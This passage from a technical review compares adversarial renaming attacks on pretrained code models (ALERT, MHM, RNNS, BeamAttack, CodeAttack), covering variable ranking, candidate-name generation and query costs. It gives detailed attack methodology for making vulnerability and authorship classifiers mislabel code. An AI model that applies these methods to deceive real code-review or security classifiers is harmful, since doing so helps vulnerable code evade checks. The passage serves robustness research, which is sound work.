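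On text, the difference in queries also depends on the number of candidate replacements. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, PWWS used between 72 and 956 more queries per success than ranking by masking, depending on the source of synonyms. An attacker would choose PWWS to change fewer words or succeed more often, not to save queries.

A compromise for code that uses fewer queries would be to test a few real candidate names per variable and rank the variables by their best results. Testing three names for each of 5 variables takes 15 queries, and an attack that renames the top-ranked variable first can reuse that variable's three results in the search. However, testing only three of 30 names could easily miss the damaging one.

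### What a negative score means

An occurrence gets a positive score if its name helps the model reach the right answer, and a negative score if the model does better without it. Suppose a safe function contains a variable named `unsafe_len`, and the classifier gives "not vulnerable" a probability of 0.80. If hiding the name raises this to 0.86, the score is −0.06.

The name `unsafe_len` already misleads the model, which helps the attacker, and most neutral replacements would lose that advantage. Sorting by score puts the variable last, which is a sensible default, while ranking by the size of the change regardless of sign would move it up the list. But a low score doesn't prove that the variable is useless to the attacker, since another name might mislead the model even more, and hiding the current name can't show whether one would.

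If ALERT does reach such a variable, the gap in its pseudocode matters, because the attack may replace the helpful name with a worse one.

Adding up the scores of a variable's occurrences is also a problem because positive and negative scores cancel. A variable with one occurrence at +0.10 and another at −0.10 gets a total of zero, the same as a variable that doesn't affect the model's output. Yet renaming it everywhere could have a large effect in either direction.

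PWWS avoids part of the difficulty by applying a softmax to the saliencies, which gives even a word with negative saliency a positive weight. If the attack multiplied raw saliency by gain, a word with negative values for both would get a positive score and could rank above a word with a small saliency and a positive gain.

### What the model sees when a name is missing

Masking and deletion produce code that no programmer would write, so part of the measured drop may come from the odd input itself. Deleting `buffer` from the body of `buffer_empty` leaves `return ->offset == 0;`, which is not valid C, while a mask at least shows where a name belongs.

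Mask tokens appeared throughout CodeBERT's pretraining, though the developer then fine-tunes the classifier on complete programs. The unknown token that ALERT uses is probably a more unusual input, because CodeBERT's tokenizer can build almost any name from smaller pieces and so should rarely have produced an unknown token during training.

If the odd token had the same effect in every query, it would not change a ranking that uses one query per variable, because it would raise all the scores equally. ALERT's sum, however, includes this effect once per occurrence. If each unknown token added 0.01 regardless of the name it hides, a variable with six occurrences would score 0.06 even if its name didn't matter. Variable B in the constructed case could be such a variable.

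Hiding every occurrence of a variable at once has a similar bias towards frequent variables, because hiding them changes more of the program. For example, hiding a loop counter that appears 40 times changes the code in 40 places. The bias is probably smaller, though, because the effects of these changes don't necessarily add up.

Hiding a name made up of several sub-tokens also shifts all the code after it. Replacing `index2dict` with a single marker shortens the input by two positions, and deleting it shortens the input by three. The classifiers in Yang and colleagues' experiments accept at most 512 tokens, so in a long program this shift can bring in code that was past the limit. The model does not receive a variable's occurrences beyond the limit, so the attacker learns nothing about the name from queries that hide them.

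Probe names reduce these problems because a probe can be a valid renaming. This matters for attacks on a remote service, which may reject a program with a missing name if it parses the code first, or may treat a typed unknown-token marker as ordinary characters if it handles input as plain text. Masking therefore assumes slightly more access than the ability to submit programs and read probabilities. Probes can also change the length of a name, but a short probe changes it less when the old name is also short.

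### Fixed and recalculated rankings

ALERT, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, RNNS and PWWS use a fixed ranking. With a *recalculated ranking*, the attacker rescores the remaining variables on the modified program after each renaming.

A fixed ranking can go out of date because variables can stand in for one another, just as occurrences of one variable can. Suppose a program has five variables, and hiding each of them everywhere gives these scores:

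| Variable | Score on the original program | Score after renaming `password` |
|---|---|---|
| `password` | 0.06 | – |
| `n` | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| `size` | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| `k` | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| `pwd` | 0.02 | 0.25 |

At first, `pwd` matters little because `password` gives the model the same clue. Once the attack has renamed `password`, `pwd` is the only clue left. Recalculating the ranking at this point takes 4 queries and puts `pwd` next. With a fixed ranking, the attack first tries 30 names each for `n`, `size` and `k`, which takes 90 queries.

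Recalculating the scores adds few queries when one query scores a variable. An attack that goes through all five variables makes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 ranking queries instead of 5, since the last variable needs no score. The current program's probability needs no new query because the search has already measured it. If the attack hid occurrences one at a time, recalculating would raise the total from 12 queries to about 34, assuming the occurrences were spread evenly across the variables. With 16 probes per variable, the total would rise from 80 to 224, more than the 150 candidate names the ranking is supposed to order.

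Both methods put the same variable first, so recalculation can help only when an attack needs several renamings, as many do. Zhang and colleagues found that ALERT's successful attacks on CodeBERT renamed between 3.5 and 7.8 variables on average, depending on the task. These averages include successes from ALERT's genetic search, which probably handles the harder programs, so they may be too high for greedy search alone.

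Renaming one identifier changes the candidate names for others, as well as their scores. The model's suggestions depend on the surrounding names, so BeamAttack, introduced in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, generates a new list each time it turns to an identifier. At the end, it also returns to identifiers it has already renamed, since a name it discarded earlier may now be the best choice. PWWS is more exposed to such changes than ALERT because it chooses both the replacements and their order using the original text, while ALERT tests each name on the current program.

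The renaming stage of *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* goes furthest in the other direction. It tests all the remaining names at every step, which in effect recalculates the available damage for each variable, so it needs no separate importance score. Recalculating a masking score also keeps the order current and takes much less computation, but it can't distinguish a variable like `buffer`, whose candidates all give the model the same information, from one whose candidates would mislead it.

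## How much the order of variables changes the outcome

Ranking the variables has a modest effect on the outcome. In controlled comparisons, a fixed ranking raised the average success rate by at most about one percentage point and reduced the number of queries by at most about a sixth. A comparison isolates the effect of order only if both attacks use the same victim model, candidate names and search.

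ALERT's win over MHM, the unranked baseline, does not meet that standard, even though Yang and colleagues gave both attacks the same candidate names. Their success rates against CodeBERT were:

| Task | MHM | ALERT, greedy stage only | ALERT, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| Clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |

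Without its genetic stage, ALERT still leads the other attack by 3 to 14 points. But besides ordering variables differently, the two attacks choose names differently and have different rules for keeping a renaming, and any of these differences could produce the lead. Running the greedy stage on a shuffled list of variables would have shown how much the ranking contributes.

The result reverses when MHM is allowed to use arbitrary names. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* compared five attacks on three models and three tasks, and MHM succeeded on 57.83% of programs on average, against 20.32% for ALERT. WIR-Random, which ranks the variables, reached 38.77%. But WIR-Random used only 213 queries per program, while MHM used 1,614, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either.

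### A random-order attack from 2022

Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2022) came much closer in *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation*. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models to detect defects in code, then attacked them. One attack picked variables at random, and another, WIR-Random, picked them by importance score. Both tried random new names for each variable and kept the best one.

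The random-order attack reduced the models' average accuracy from 62.2% to 18.2%, and the ranked attack reduced it to 17.7%. Ranking lowered accuracy further for all eight models, but only by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The average success rates differed by just under one point. The two attacks used almost the same number of queries, 130 and 129 per program.

A further version kept the random order but tried more names for each variable. It reduced average accuracy to 13.0%, a gain about ten times as large as that from ranking, but used 583 queries. The team concluded that the choice of new names matters more than the choice of variables. They suggested that ranking matters more in English text because a text offers more places to attack than a program.

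The results for code summarization, where the model writes a short description of a function, were similar. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference description, fell to 3.37 with random order and to 3.24 with ranking. Ranking was slightly less effective than random order against two of the eight models.

### The design of the 2025 benchmark

The benchmark by Wen and colleagues allows a more detailed comparison. Using the three models and four tasks introduced earlier, they separated the attack into the source of names, the ranking and the search algorithm, so they could change one and keep the other two.

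Two of the three name sources filter suggestions from a masked language model. *Token-based* selection keeps the names most similar to the old one, and *code-based* selection keeps those that change the whole program's embedding least. The third source produces random strings. The seven search algorithms include greedy search, MHM and a genetic algorithm.

For the ranking experiment, Wen and colleagues compared random order with four rankings. They scored variables either by masking them or by substituting a set of probe names, as RNNS does. With each scoring method, they tested one fixed ranking and one recalculated ranking. They ran all five orders with *beam search* of width 2, which keeps the two best altered programs after each variable and tries new names for the next variable in both.

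### What the query counts measure

The query averages in this benchmark run to tens of thousands, almost certainly because they are totals per 100 programs. The published figure for greedy search against CodeBERT on authorship attribution is 46,172.48. CodeBERT classified 109 test programs correctly, so the total would be 46,172.48 × 109 / 100 = 50,328 queries, which is a whole number, as a query count must be. The same calculation gives whole numbers for the other authorship results. The attack therefore used about 462 queries per program.

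Other measurements fit this reading. MHM's count for CodeBERT on clone detection is 2,247 when divided by 100, close to the 1,884 that *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* reports for the same task and dataset.

Wen and colleagues' average query counts must include failed attacks, despite their definition of the query count. On the 109 authorship programs, MHM used 244,385 queries and succeeded 26 times. If that total covered only the successful attacks, each would have taken about 9,400 queries on average, but MHM's usual limit of 100 rounds with 30 names each allows only 3,000.

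### Ranked and random order compared

The table gives averages over the three models and four tasks, with the published query counts divided by 100.

| Order of variables | Success, token-based names | Queries per program | Success, code-based names | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.88% | 514 | 51.40% | 719 |
| Masking, fixed | 46.10% | 439 | 52.32% | 594 |
| Probe names, fixed | 46.55% | 460 | 52.48% | 623 |
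| Masking, recalculated | 46.67% | 549 | 52.87% | 708 |
| Probe names, recalculated | 47.39% | 1,615 | 53.44% | 1,693 |

With token-based names, a fixed masking-based ranking raised the success rate by 0.2 points and reduced the number of queries by 14.5%. With code-based names, it raised the success rate by 0.9 points and reduced the number of queries by 17.4%. Switching from token-based to code-based names raised the success rate more, by 5.5 to 6.2 points, regardless of the order.

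Even random order did much better than MHM, which used the same token-based names and succeeded on 38.0% of programs. An attack can therefore beat MHM without ranking variables, and ranking probably explains only a small part of ALERT's lead.

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Success with token-based names, random → fixed masking | Queries saved | Success with code-based names, random → fixed masking | Queries saved |
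|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 51.45% → 52.07% | 14.9% | 60.85% → 64.75% | 21.5% |
| Clone detection | 16.88% → 16.35% | 18.9% | 12.95% → 12.42% | 17.9% |
| Problem classification | 53.24% → 53.77% | 13.4% | 65.00% → 65.00% | 15.0% |
| Vulnerability detection | 61.94% → 62.21% | 3.8% | 66.82% → 67.09% | 5.0% |

With code-based names, the average gain in success over random order comes entirely from authorship attribution, where the gap is 3.9 points, or about 12 of 311 attacks. All four rankings scored between 64.7% and 65.1%, so random order may really have made some attacks fail, but another shuffle of the same variables could have given a different result.

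### Why the savings are probably smaller

The saving in queries on clone detection is suspicious because most of those attacks failed. A failed attack tries every name whatever the order of variables, so a better order should not save queries. The CodeT5 results seem to explain the saving. With token-based names, greedy search against CodeT5 averaged 171 queries and succeeded on 4.29% of programs under masking-based ranking, compared with 337 queries and 8.14% under probe-based ranking.

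Changing the order can't double the number of queries when more than 90% of attacks fail. MHM, which doesn't rank variables, also averaged only 1,282 queries against CodeT5, compared with 2,247 and 2,460 against the other two models. The most likely explanation is that some of the CodeT5 runs covered only about half of the programs, but the averages were calculated by dividing by all of them.

The beam search in the ranking experiment has the same irregularity, with 320 queries for CodeT5 and 556 and 573 for the other models. Doubling the CodeT5 figure reduces the saving on clone detection from 18.9% to about 1%, and the average saving with token-based names from 14.5% to about 9%. The correction would also raise the success rate for masking on clone detection slightly above that of random order.

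The counts also seem to omit the queries needed for a fixed ranking. In the authorship task, greedy search with RNNS's probe-based ranking averaged 385 queries with token-based names. Assuming Wen and colleagues kept the original RNNS's 16 probes per variable, each variable takes at most 46 queries (16 probes and 30 names), so the programs must have had at least eight variables on average. Probing eight variables takes 128 queries, yet the reported average for the same attack with random strings is only 57.

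If the reported counts leave out the ranking queries, masking each variable once would add only about ten queries for a typical program. ALERT's method, which masks every occurrence separately, might add several dozen, which would cancel most of the 48-query saving that remains after the CodeT5 correction. Probe-based ranking would probably save nothing, because it reduced the reported count on authorship attribution with token-based names by 134 queries, about as many as the probes would take.

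### How the results fit the cost argument

The counts include failed attacks, so the reported savings should be compared with the average saving per program in the earlier 5-variable illustration, not with its 64% saving on successful attacks. In that illustration, success rates of 46% and 52% would give average savings of about 14% and 17%. The breakdown by task shows that these figures nearly match the reported averages only by coincidence.

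The corrected result for clone detection fits the argument, since ranking can save little when few attacks succeed. Authorship attribution also fits, because its programs took the most queries under random order. This suggests that they have many variables, so a good ranking can skip many useless lists.

The success rate alone doesn't easily explain the result for vulnerability detection, which has the highest rate but the smallest uncorrected saving. Its programs took only 235 queries under random order with token-based names, compared with 828 for authorship, so there were fewer lists to skip. The classifier's low accuracy also suggests that it may often give the correct label a probability not far above 0.5. If several variables can then flip the label, random order soon reaches one of them.

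### Whether recalculating the ranking helps

Recalculating a probe-based ranking gave the highest average success rates, 47.39% with token-based names and 53.44% with code-based names. These rates were only 1.3 and 1.1 points higher than those of fixed masking, and recalculating took about 3.7 and 2.8 times as many queries.

Recalculating the ranking helped most on vulnerability detection, where it raised the success rate by about 2.6 points with either kind of name but took roughly three times as many queries. On authorship attribution, it brought no measurable gain, although it took 4.2 times as many queries with token-based names. If variables like `password` and `pwd` often gave the model the same information, updating the ranking should have helped more.

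Recalculated masking is a less query-intensive compromise. Compared with random order, it gained 0.8 points with token-based names while using 7% more queries, and 1.5 points with code-based names while using 2% fewer. An attacker without a strict query limit could reasonably choose it, but the improvement is small.

### What beam search leaves open

A poor order might reduce the number of successful attacks more for plain greedy search than for beam search. If an early renaming turns out badly, greedy search has to continue from its only program, while beam search still has a second one to work with.

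But the saving in queries should be smaller. Once the beam contains two programs, trying 30 names takes 60 queries, so skipping a useless list saves twice as many queries as in greedy search. A fixed ranking takes the same number of queries in both searches. In the 5-variable illustration, a beam of width 2 would lower the success rate at which ranking saves as many queries as it uses from 20% to about 12%.

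Wen and colleagues also ran greedy search with different rankings. With clone detection excluded because of the CodeT5 problem, the average success rates with token-based names were 55.1% for fixed masking, 55.2% for fixed probes and 55.7% for recalculated masking. Recalculation took 19% more queries than fixed masking. The choice of ranking thus matters little under greedy search, but they didn't test random order, so these runs don't measure how much any ranking improves on no ranking.

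The best evidence on whether variable order matters more without beam search comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose attacks kept only one program at a time. Ordering the variables by importance gained them just under one point, which suggests that order does not have a large effect even without beam search, at least for defect detection with random names.

### Where in the program a name appears

An attacker can also order variables by a general rule, without spending queries on each program. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* tested whether names in certain kinds of statement are better targets. The researchers attacked CodeBERT with MHM and WIR-Random, allowing them to rename at most one or three names from a given kind of statement. These are the success rates for MHM, with the limit of one name before the slash and three after it:

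| Position of the names | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Code summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method name and parameters | 11.01% / 17.90% | 11.16% / 19.81% | 61.32% / 88.81% |
| `return` | 11.08% / 11.26% | 10.60% / 10.60% | 26.81% / 29.77% |
| `if` | 15.07% / 23.37% | 12.38% / 21.07% | 24.81% / 32.40% |
| `throw` | 10.81% / 13.39% | 7.37% / 7.37% | 25.21% / 27.12% |
| `try` | 13.78% / 23.89% | 8.41% / 15.24% | 22.87% / 30.77% |
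| `for` | 16.11% / 26.05% | 10.98% / 18.40% | 26.73% / 35.14% |

The method name and parameters matter most for summarization, probably because a method's name often describes what it does. However, an attack restricted to local variables can't change that name.

For the two classification tasks, the differences are modest when the attack may change only one name. They grow when it may change up to three, but this is partly because some statements contain more names than others. In vulnerability detection, raising the limit did not change the results for `return` and `throw`, presumably because these statements rarely contained a second name to change.

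The rows also cover different programs. Only 741 of the 4,000 clone-detection examples had names in a `for` statement, while all 4,000 had a method name or parameters to change. Programs with loops may be easier to attack for other reasons, so the figures don't prove that appearing in a loop makes a variable a better target.

BeamAttack, from the same study, uses these results to set a fixed order for each task. For clone detection, it starts with names in `for` statements, then moves to `if`, `try`, the method name and parameters, `throw`, `return`, and everything else. It runs a beam search within each group and allows more rounds for groups that did well in the experiment.

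This order requires no queries on the program under attack, so it can save queries even when few attacks succeed. However, the attacker must first run the experiment on programs and a classifier similar enough for the order to carry over.

BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT in all 18 combinations of model, task and dataset, by about 21% in relative terms. It averaged 1,690 queries per program, compared with 1,920 for ALERT, and needed fewer in 15 of the combinations. Against CodeBERT on BigCloneBench, BeamAttack succeeded on 22.43% of programs with 1,993 queries, while ALERT succeeded on 14.48% with 2,264. On a second clone-detection dataset, drawn from Google Code Jam, BeamAttack succeeded more often (11.84% compared with 6.85%) but used more queries (4,702 compared with 4,009).

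The order of statements may account for only part of this improvement, because BeamAttack also replaces ALERT's two searches with beam search and revises its candidate lists and earlier renamings. Running BeamAttack with the groups of statements in random order would separate the effect of the order from that of the other changes.

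## Candidate names predicted by a masked language model

ALERT uses the pretrained model's masked-token prediction to suggest replacements for the pieces of a variable's name. It then joins the replacements into full names and keeps the ones whose embeddings are closest to that of the original name.

### From `index2dict` to a list of names

Suppose the variable `index2dict` occurs in the line `index2dict[i] = row`. For this occurrence, ALERT works as follows (the predicted tokens are made up):

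1. The tokenizer splits the name into `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. The pretrained model ranks replacements for each sub-token, such as `key` and `id` for `index`, `to` and `_` for `2`, and `map` and `list` for `dict`.
3. ALERT combines the predictions into new sequences, such as `key`, `to`, `map`.
4. It puts each sequence into the code in place of the old one, and the model computes an embedding for each of the three sub-tokens in that context.
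5. It joins the three embeddings end to end and computes their cosine similarity with the original name's embeddings, joined in the same way.
6. It keeps the most similar sequences and turns them back into names, such as `keytomap`.

ALERT repeats this for every occurrence of the variable, then merges the lists and removes duplicates and invalid names. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues generated 60 candidates per occurrence and kept the 30 most similar.

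The paper doesn't specify how the attack combines the predictions in step 3. Sixty predictions for each of three sub-tokens would give 60³ = 216,000 combinations, so the attack can't try them all. Joining the three top predictions, then the three second-ranked ones, and so on would give exactly 60 candidate names.

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If all the sub-token embeddings have about the same length, the similarity of two joined vectors is simply the average of the similarities at each position. Replacing only `dict` might give 0.98, 0.97 and 0.60, for an average of 0.85. (The first two fall slightly short of 1 because an embedding also depends on the neighbouring tokens.) Replacing all three sub-tokens with moderately close ones might give 0.75 each. The ranking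 therefore tends to favour names that keep most of the original's pieces, even if the one new piece is a poor match.

ALERT removes invalid names only after this ranking, so invalid names can take up some of the 30 places. For example, a candidate that begins with a digit might take the place of a valid name ranked 31st.

ALERT also evaluates candidate names separately at each occurrence of the variable. A name can enter the merged list because it suits the line that creates the dictionary, and the attack then also uses it where the program prints an entry, even if it reads oddly there.

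### Names from a real run

The candidate names in a real attack can be much stranger than `keytomap`. ALERT's public code repository, *attack pretrain models of code*, contains a log of an attack on one function in the vulnerability task. ALERT first renamed `p` to `php`, which lowered the true label's probability from 0.599 to 0.502. It then renamed `extradata` to `extadata`, which lowered the probability to 0.479 and flipped the model's prediction.

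The repository also has a log of MHM attacking the same function with ALERT's candidate names. MHM renamed the same variables repeatedly, so its log reveals more of each list:

| Original name | Names that MHM tried |
|---|---|
| `extradata_size` | `extradada_address`, `extradada_capacity`, `extradATA_capacity` |
| `oggstream` | `oggrun`, `ottsystem`, `otttable`, `oggfile`, `oggcloud`, `ottchannel`, `ogform`, `gowstage` |
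| `bitexact` | `bitextract`, `ittexract`, `biteexact`, `bitepexacting`, `ittexacts`, `itteXACT` |
| `vendor` | `voy`, `ivoy`, `coid`, `vsoice` |
| `p` | `tp`, `up`, `point`, `a` |

Some of the pieces are sensible, since a programmer might well write `capacity` for `size` or `file` for `stream`. But `ott` means nothing in place of `ogg`, the name of an audio format, and `ittexacts` isn't a plausible name for anything. This is probably because the model ranks replacements for each piece independently of the replacement ALERT will choose for the next one, so two pieces that each fit the original name may not fit each other.

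### Why a plausible name can change the label

The masked language model estimates how common a name is in similar code, while the classifier estimates which label goes with the code. A name that fits the code can therefore still change the classifier's answer if it is more common in code with one label than in code with the other.

Suppose the rest of a function gives no hint of whether it is vulnerable, so the odds are even. Among functions like it, the names `buffer` and `queue` have these made-up frequencies:

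| Name | Safe functions | Vulnerable functions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `buffer` | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| `queue` | 4% | 8% | 6% |

Both names are common enough for a masked language model to predict. A classifier that has learned these frequencies would give "safe" a probability of 12 / (12 + 8) = 60% with `buffer` and 4 / (4 + 8) = 33% with `queue`. The masked prediction depends on the average of a name's frequencies in the two classes, while the classification depends on their ratio, which can vary widely even when the average is high.

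The classifier may also have learned a chance correlation between a name and vulnerability from its training data. In a training set the size of Devign's, a moderately rare name might occur in only five functions. If four of those happen to be vulnerable, the classifier could treat the name as a sign of vulnerability.

This explanation doesn't cover `extadata`, which probably never occurred in the training data. Such a name may affect the classifier through its individual pieces, or because replacing the original name removes a useful clue.

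### What the similarity filter removes

ALERT's similarity filter makes the new names less conspicuous, but it probably also removes some of the most damaging ones. The victim model starts from the same pretrained weights that ALERT uses to compute similarity, so two names with nearly the same pretrained embedding are likely to affect the victim similarly, unless fine-tuning has made their embeddings diverge. ALERT discards the 30 candidates whose embeddings differ most from the original name's.

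Yang and colleagues didn't attack the same programs with the 30 discarded names, which would have shown how much the filter lowers the attack's success rate. Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence from RNNS, an attack that takes its names from real code. They found that it succeeded more often without its limits on similarity and name length.

An attack doesn't always need a name far in meaning from the original. In the `buffer_empty` example, the original version of MHM flipped the predicted label by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, but ALERT also flipped it by renaming `buffer` to `queue`.

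ALERT also keeps 30 of the 60 candidates regardless of how close they are to the original name, so it can discard good matches for one variable and keep poor ones for another. A minimum similarity would avoid this but might leave some variables with no candidates.

### CodeAttack's constraints

CodeAttack does set a minimum, though for the program as a whole. Jha and Reddy mask all the sub-tokens of a chosen token together, combine CodeBERT's predictions, and take the top 50 as initial candidates. They then use a code tokenizer to sort the contents of each candidate into keywords, identifiers, operators and arguments (literal values such as numbers and strings). Operators here include brackets and punctuation. A candidate s for the token v has to meet two conditions:

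- **Operators:** s has at most one operator more or one fewer than v, that is, |Op(v)| − 1 ≤ |Op(s)| ≤ |Op(v)| + 1.
- **Token class:** s has the same classes of token as v, and the same number of them, leaving operators aside.

The first condition is meant to allow small typing errors, such as an extra bracket after a name. The second prevents a variable from turning into a keyword or a number. The attack may change at most 40% of the program's tokens, and the cosine similarity between the original and altered programs must be at least 0.5.

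These conditions don't preserve the program's behaviour. In one of Jha and Reddy's examples, CodeAttack changes `WriteByte(byte b)` in a C# program to `WriteByte(bytes b)`, which replaces a built-in type with a word that isn't one. In a sample of altered programs, three annotators judged only 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76% of the Python programs to be syntactically correct.

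An attacker who wants valid renamings could still use the masking step, with the token-class condition as a first check. But the attack would have to exclude operators and rename every occurrence of each identifier it changes.

### Ranking names by the whole program

For their token-based names, Wen and colleagues follow ALERT, generating up to 60 names per variable from CodeBERT's predictions and keeping 30. For code-based names, they generate up to 500, embed the whole program with each name in place, and keep the 90 names that change the embedding least.

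In a C function, greedy search succeeded by renaming the parameter `pic` to `pc` when it used the token-based names and to `pics` when it used the code-based ones. Both resemble the original, so the example doesn't show much about how the methods differ.

In the earlier comparison of variable orders, code-based names succeeded more often on average than token-based ones, although the code-based filter should in theory hinder the attack even more directly than ALERT's. The classifier predicts from a vector for the whole program, and the code-based filter favours names that barely change such a vector.

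One likely reason is that the lists are three times as long and draw on a much larger pool, so they can include names that CodeBERT ranks far below the top 60. Another is that fine-tuning changes the whole-program vector to separate the classes, so two versions of a program can have almost identical vectors in the pretrained model and still fall on different sides of the victim's decision boundary. Because the two methods differ in list length as well as in the measure of similarity, the comparison can't show which measure is better.

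### Names of similar length

ALERT replaces sub-tokens one for one, so a new name has about as many sub-tokens as the old one. If the tokenizer keeps `buffer` whole, ALERT can rename it to `queue` but not to `input_buffer`. This limits the choice of names, but it also keeps the input roughly the same length, so a changed prediction is less likely to result from shifted token positions.

The match is only approximate because the victim's tokenizer splits the finished name again. ALERT might assemble `keytomap` from `key`, `to` and `map`, but the tokenizer might split it into `key`, `tom` and `ap`. ALERT would then have measured the similarity of a sequence that the victim never receives.

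Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that ALERT's names usually stay close to the original length. For 15 of 18 victim models, the old and new names differed in length by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 characters. For the other three, all CodeT5 models that classify programs by the problem they solve, the average was between 4.1 and 4.7. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this larger difference.

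### Which model generates the names

When ALERT generates names with the model that the victim is built on, the generator and the victim share a tokenizer and have similar embeddings, but the attack can also work with a different generator. Wen and colleagues used CodeBERT to generate names for all their victims, including CodeT5. Greedy search with token-based names fooled CodeT5 on 71.0% of programs in vulnerability detection and 73.8% in authorship attribution, compared with 54.6% and 33.9% for CodeBERT.

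These figures suggest that an attacker facing an unfamiliar service doesn't have to identify the underlying model before making a list of names. They don't show that an unrelated generator is just as good, because CodeT5 may be easier to fool on these tasks. Attacking CodeT5 again with names it generated itself would test this.

### Computation instead of queries

Generating the names requires no victim queries but many runs of the pretrained model. In the earlier example with 5 variables and 12 occurrences, computing embeddings for 60 candidates per occurrence takes 720 runs. The code-based method would need up to 5 × 500 = 2,500 runs, each on the whole program. By comparison, a failed attack with fixed lists of 30 names makes only 162 victim queries.

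These runs take little time on a graphics card, which can process many candidates at once, and they aren't subject to a service's query limit. The lists depend only on the program and the generator, so the attacker can reuse them against other victim models or with other search algorithms. ALERT's repository stores them in files that each cover 400 test programs, and MHM's run on the same function used the same names.

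Yang and colleagues say that querying the victim model took the most time in their experiments. That may be because they had generated the candidate names beforehand. The logged ALERT attack took 0.14 minutes for 148 queries, which probably doesn't include the time spent generating the names.

### The objection to small lists

In the RNNS paper, Zhang and colleagues object that ALERT's lists are short and lack diversity. This lowers the highest success rate any search can reach, because no algorithm can succeed if no combination of the listed names flips the label. They put the lists at 60 names per variable, whereas Yang and colleagues keep 30 per occurrence before merging.

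The logged run illustrates the lack of diversity. MHM's six names for `bitexact` are nearly all misspellings of the same word, and none moved the true label's probability by more than 0.02. The names for `p` are more varied, and two of them, `php` and `a`, lowered that probability by 0.10 and 0.07. This is only one function, and `p` may have mattered more to the classifier to begin with.

Yang and colleagues restrict the names to make the altered code look natural to a programmer. They cite Tao and colleagues, who found that reviewers of two large software projects rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or for breaking coding conventions. An attacker whose code has to pass human review therefore has a reason to accept a lower success rate. This reason is weaker if only an automatic tool checks the code.

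It also depends on the names looking natural, and the evidence on that conflicts. Programmers in Yang and colleagues' user study rated ALERT's examples as natural, but in *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 gave them an average of only 1.94 out of 5. The paper also shows an attack renaming `swapBlank` to `swapBlace`, a half-changed word like `extadata`.

Much of this problem seems to come from building names out of separately predicted pieces, and an attacker could avoid it and still use the similarity filter. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* collects whole identifiers from a sample of public code and keeps those spelled most like the original. Programmers chose these names, but keeping only similar spellings may exclude the most damaging ones.

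## Candidate names found by nearest-neighbour search in embedding space

Taking whole names from real code avoids half-changed words like `extadata`, but a large collection of code contains far more names than an attack can try on the victim model. To narrow them down with nearest-neighbour search, the attacker computes an embedding for every name, chooses a point in the embedding space, and tries only the names closest to that point.

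To build a *fixed list*, the attacker collects the nearest neighbours of the variable's original name before trying any of them. In a *moving search*, the attacker tries a batch of names, sees which one lowers the true label's probability most, and uses that result to choose the centre of the next batch.

Suppose that renaming `len` to `quota` would flip the label, but `quota` is only the 200th-closest name to `len`. A fixed list of the 60 closest names doesn't include `quota`, and a fixed list of 200 reaches it on the last query. A moving search with batches of 60 could find it in the second batch if a name in the first batch, such as `limit`, lowers the probability and has `quota` as a close neighbour. If no name near `len` lowers the probability, the moving search stays near `len` and never reaches `quota`.

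An attacker can reuse a fixed list of candidate names, such as one of ALERT's, against other victim models. A moving search, such as the one RNNS uses, depends on the victim model's outputs, so it has to start again for each model. Strike, presented in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* in September 2026, uses fixed lists.

### The pool of names in RNNS

To build the pool, Zhang and colleagues extract every variable name from the task's dataset and remove duplicates. A *name encoder* then turns each sub-token of a name into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the name's embedding. The encoder is trained by masked-token prediction on CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code. It is separate from the victim model, so preparing the pool requires no queries to the victim.

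RNNS can directly compare names with different numbers of sub-tokens, such as `buffer` and `in_buf`, because it averages each name's sub-token embeddings into a vector of fixed size. ALERT instead replaces sub-tokens one for one, so its candidates have the same number of sub-tokens as the original name.

RNNS also embeds each name on its own, while ALERT embeds it within the program. The attacker therefore computes each embedding only once for the whole dataset, but RNNS selects names without checking whether they suit the surrounding code. For example, `i` has the same neighbours whether it counts loop iterations or stores an electric current.

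*RNNS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same work, gives another reason for using real names. It argues that model-generated names have their own word-frequency patterns, which a defender might detect. A defender could still notice a real name in an unlikely place.

The pool probably gives the attacker an advantage that many real attackers wouldn't have. If it includes names from the victim's training examples, the classifier may have learned to associate those names with particular labels. In authorship attribution, for instance, the pool would contain other programmers' favourite names. Someone attacking a commercial service would usually have to collect names from different code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small or uniform pool can lower the success rate.

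### The limits on similarity and length

A name s is eligible to replace the variable v only if it meets both of these conditions, where E is the name encoder:

1 − cos(E(s), E(v)) < 0.15

|length(s) − length(v)| < 4

The first condition requires a cosine similarity above 0.85. The second allows the names to differ in length by up to three characters, so `buffer` can become a name of three to nine characters, and `i` a name of at most four.

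Both conditions compare each new name with the original, even after several moves, so small moves can't add up to a name outside the limits.

An eligible name can still look unrelated to the original. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, RNNS made a classifier mislabel a Java program by renaming `b` to `h`, two names with little in common beyond being single letters. The limit of 0.15 is stricter with some encoders than with others, because encoders differ in how close together they place most names.

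### How the search moves

The centre of the search is called the *seed*. For each variable, RNNS keeps the current name, the previous name, and a smoothed record of past moves, written m here. At the start of each round, it computes

Δ = E(current) − E(previous)

m ← (1 − α) · m + α · Δ

seed = E(current) + m

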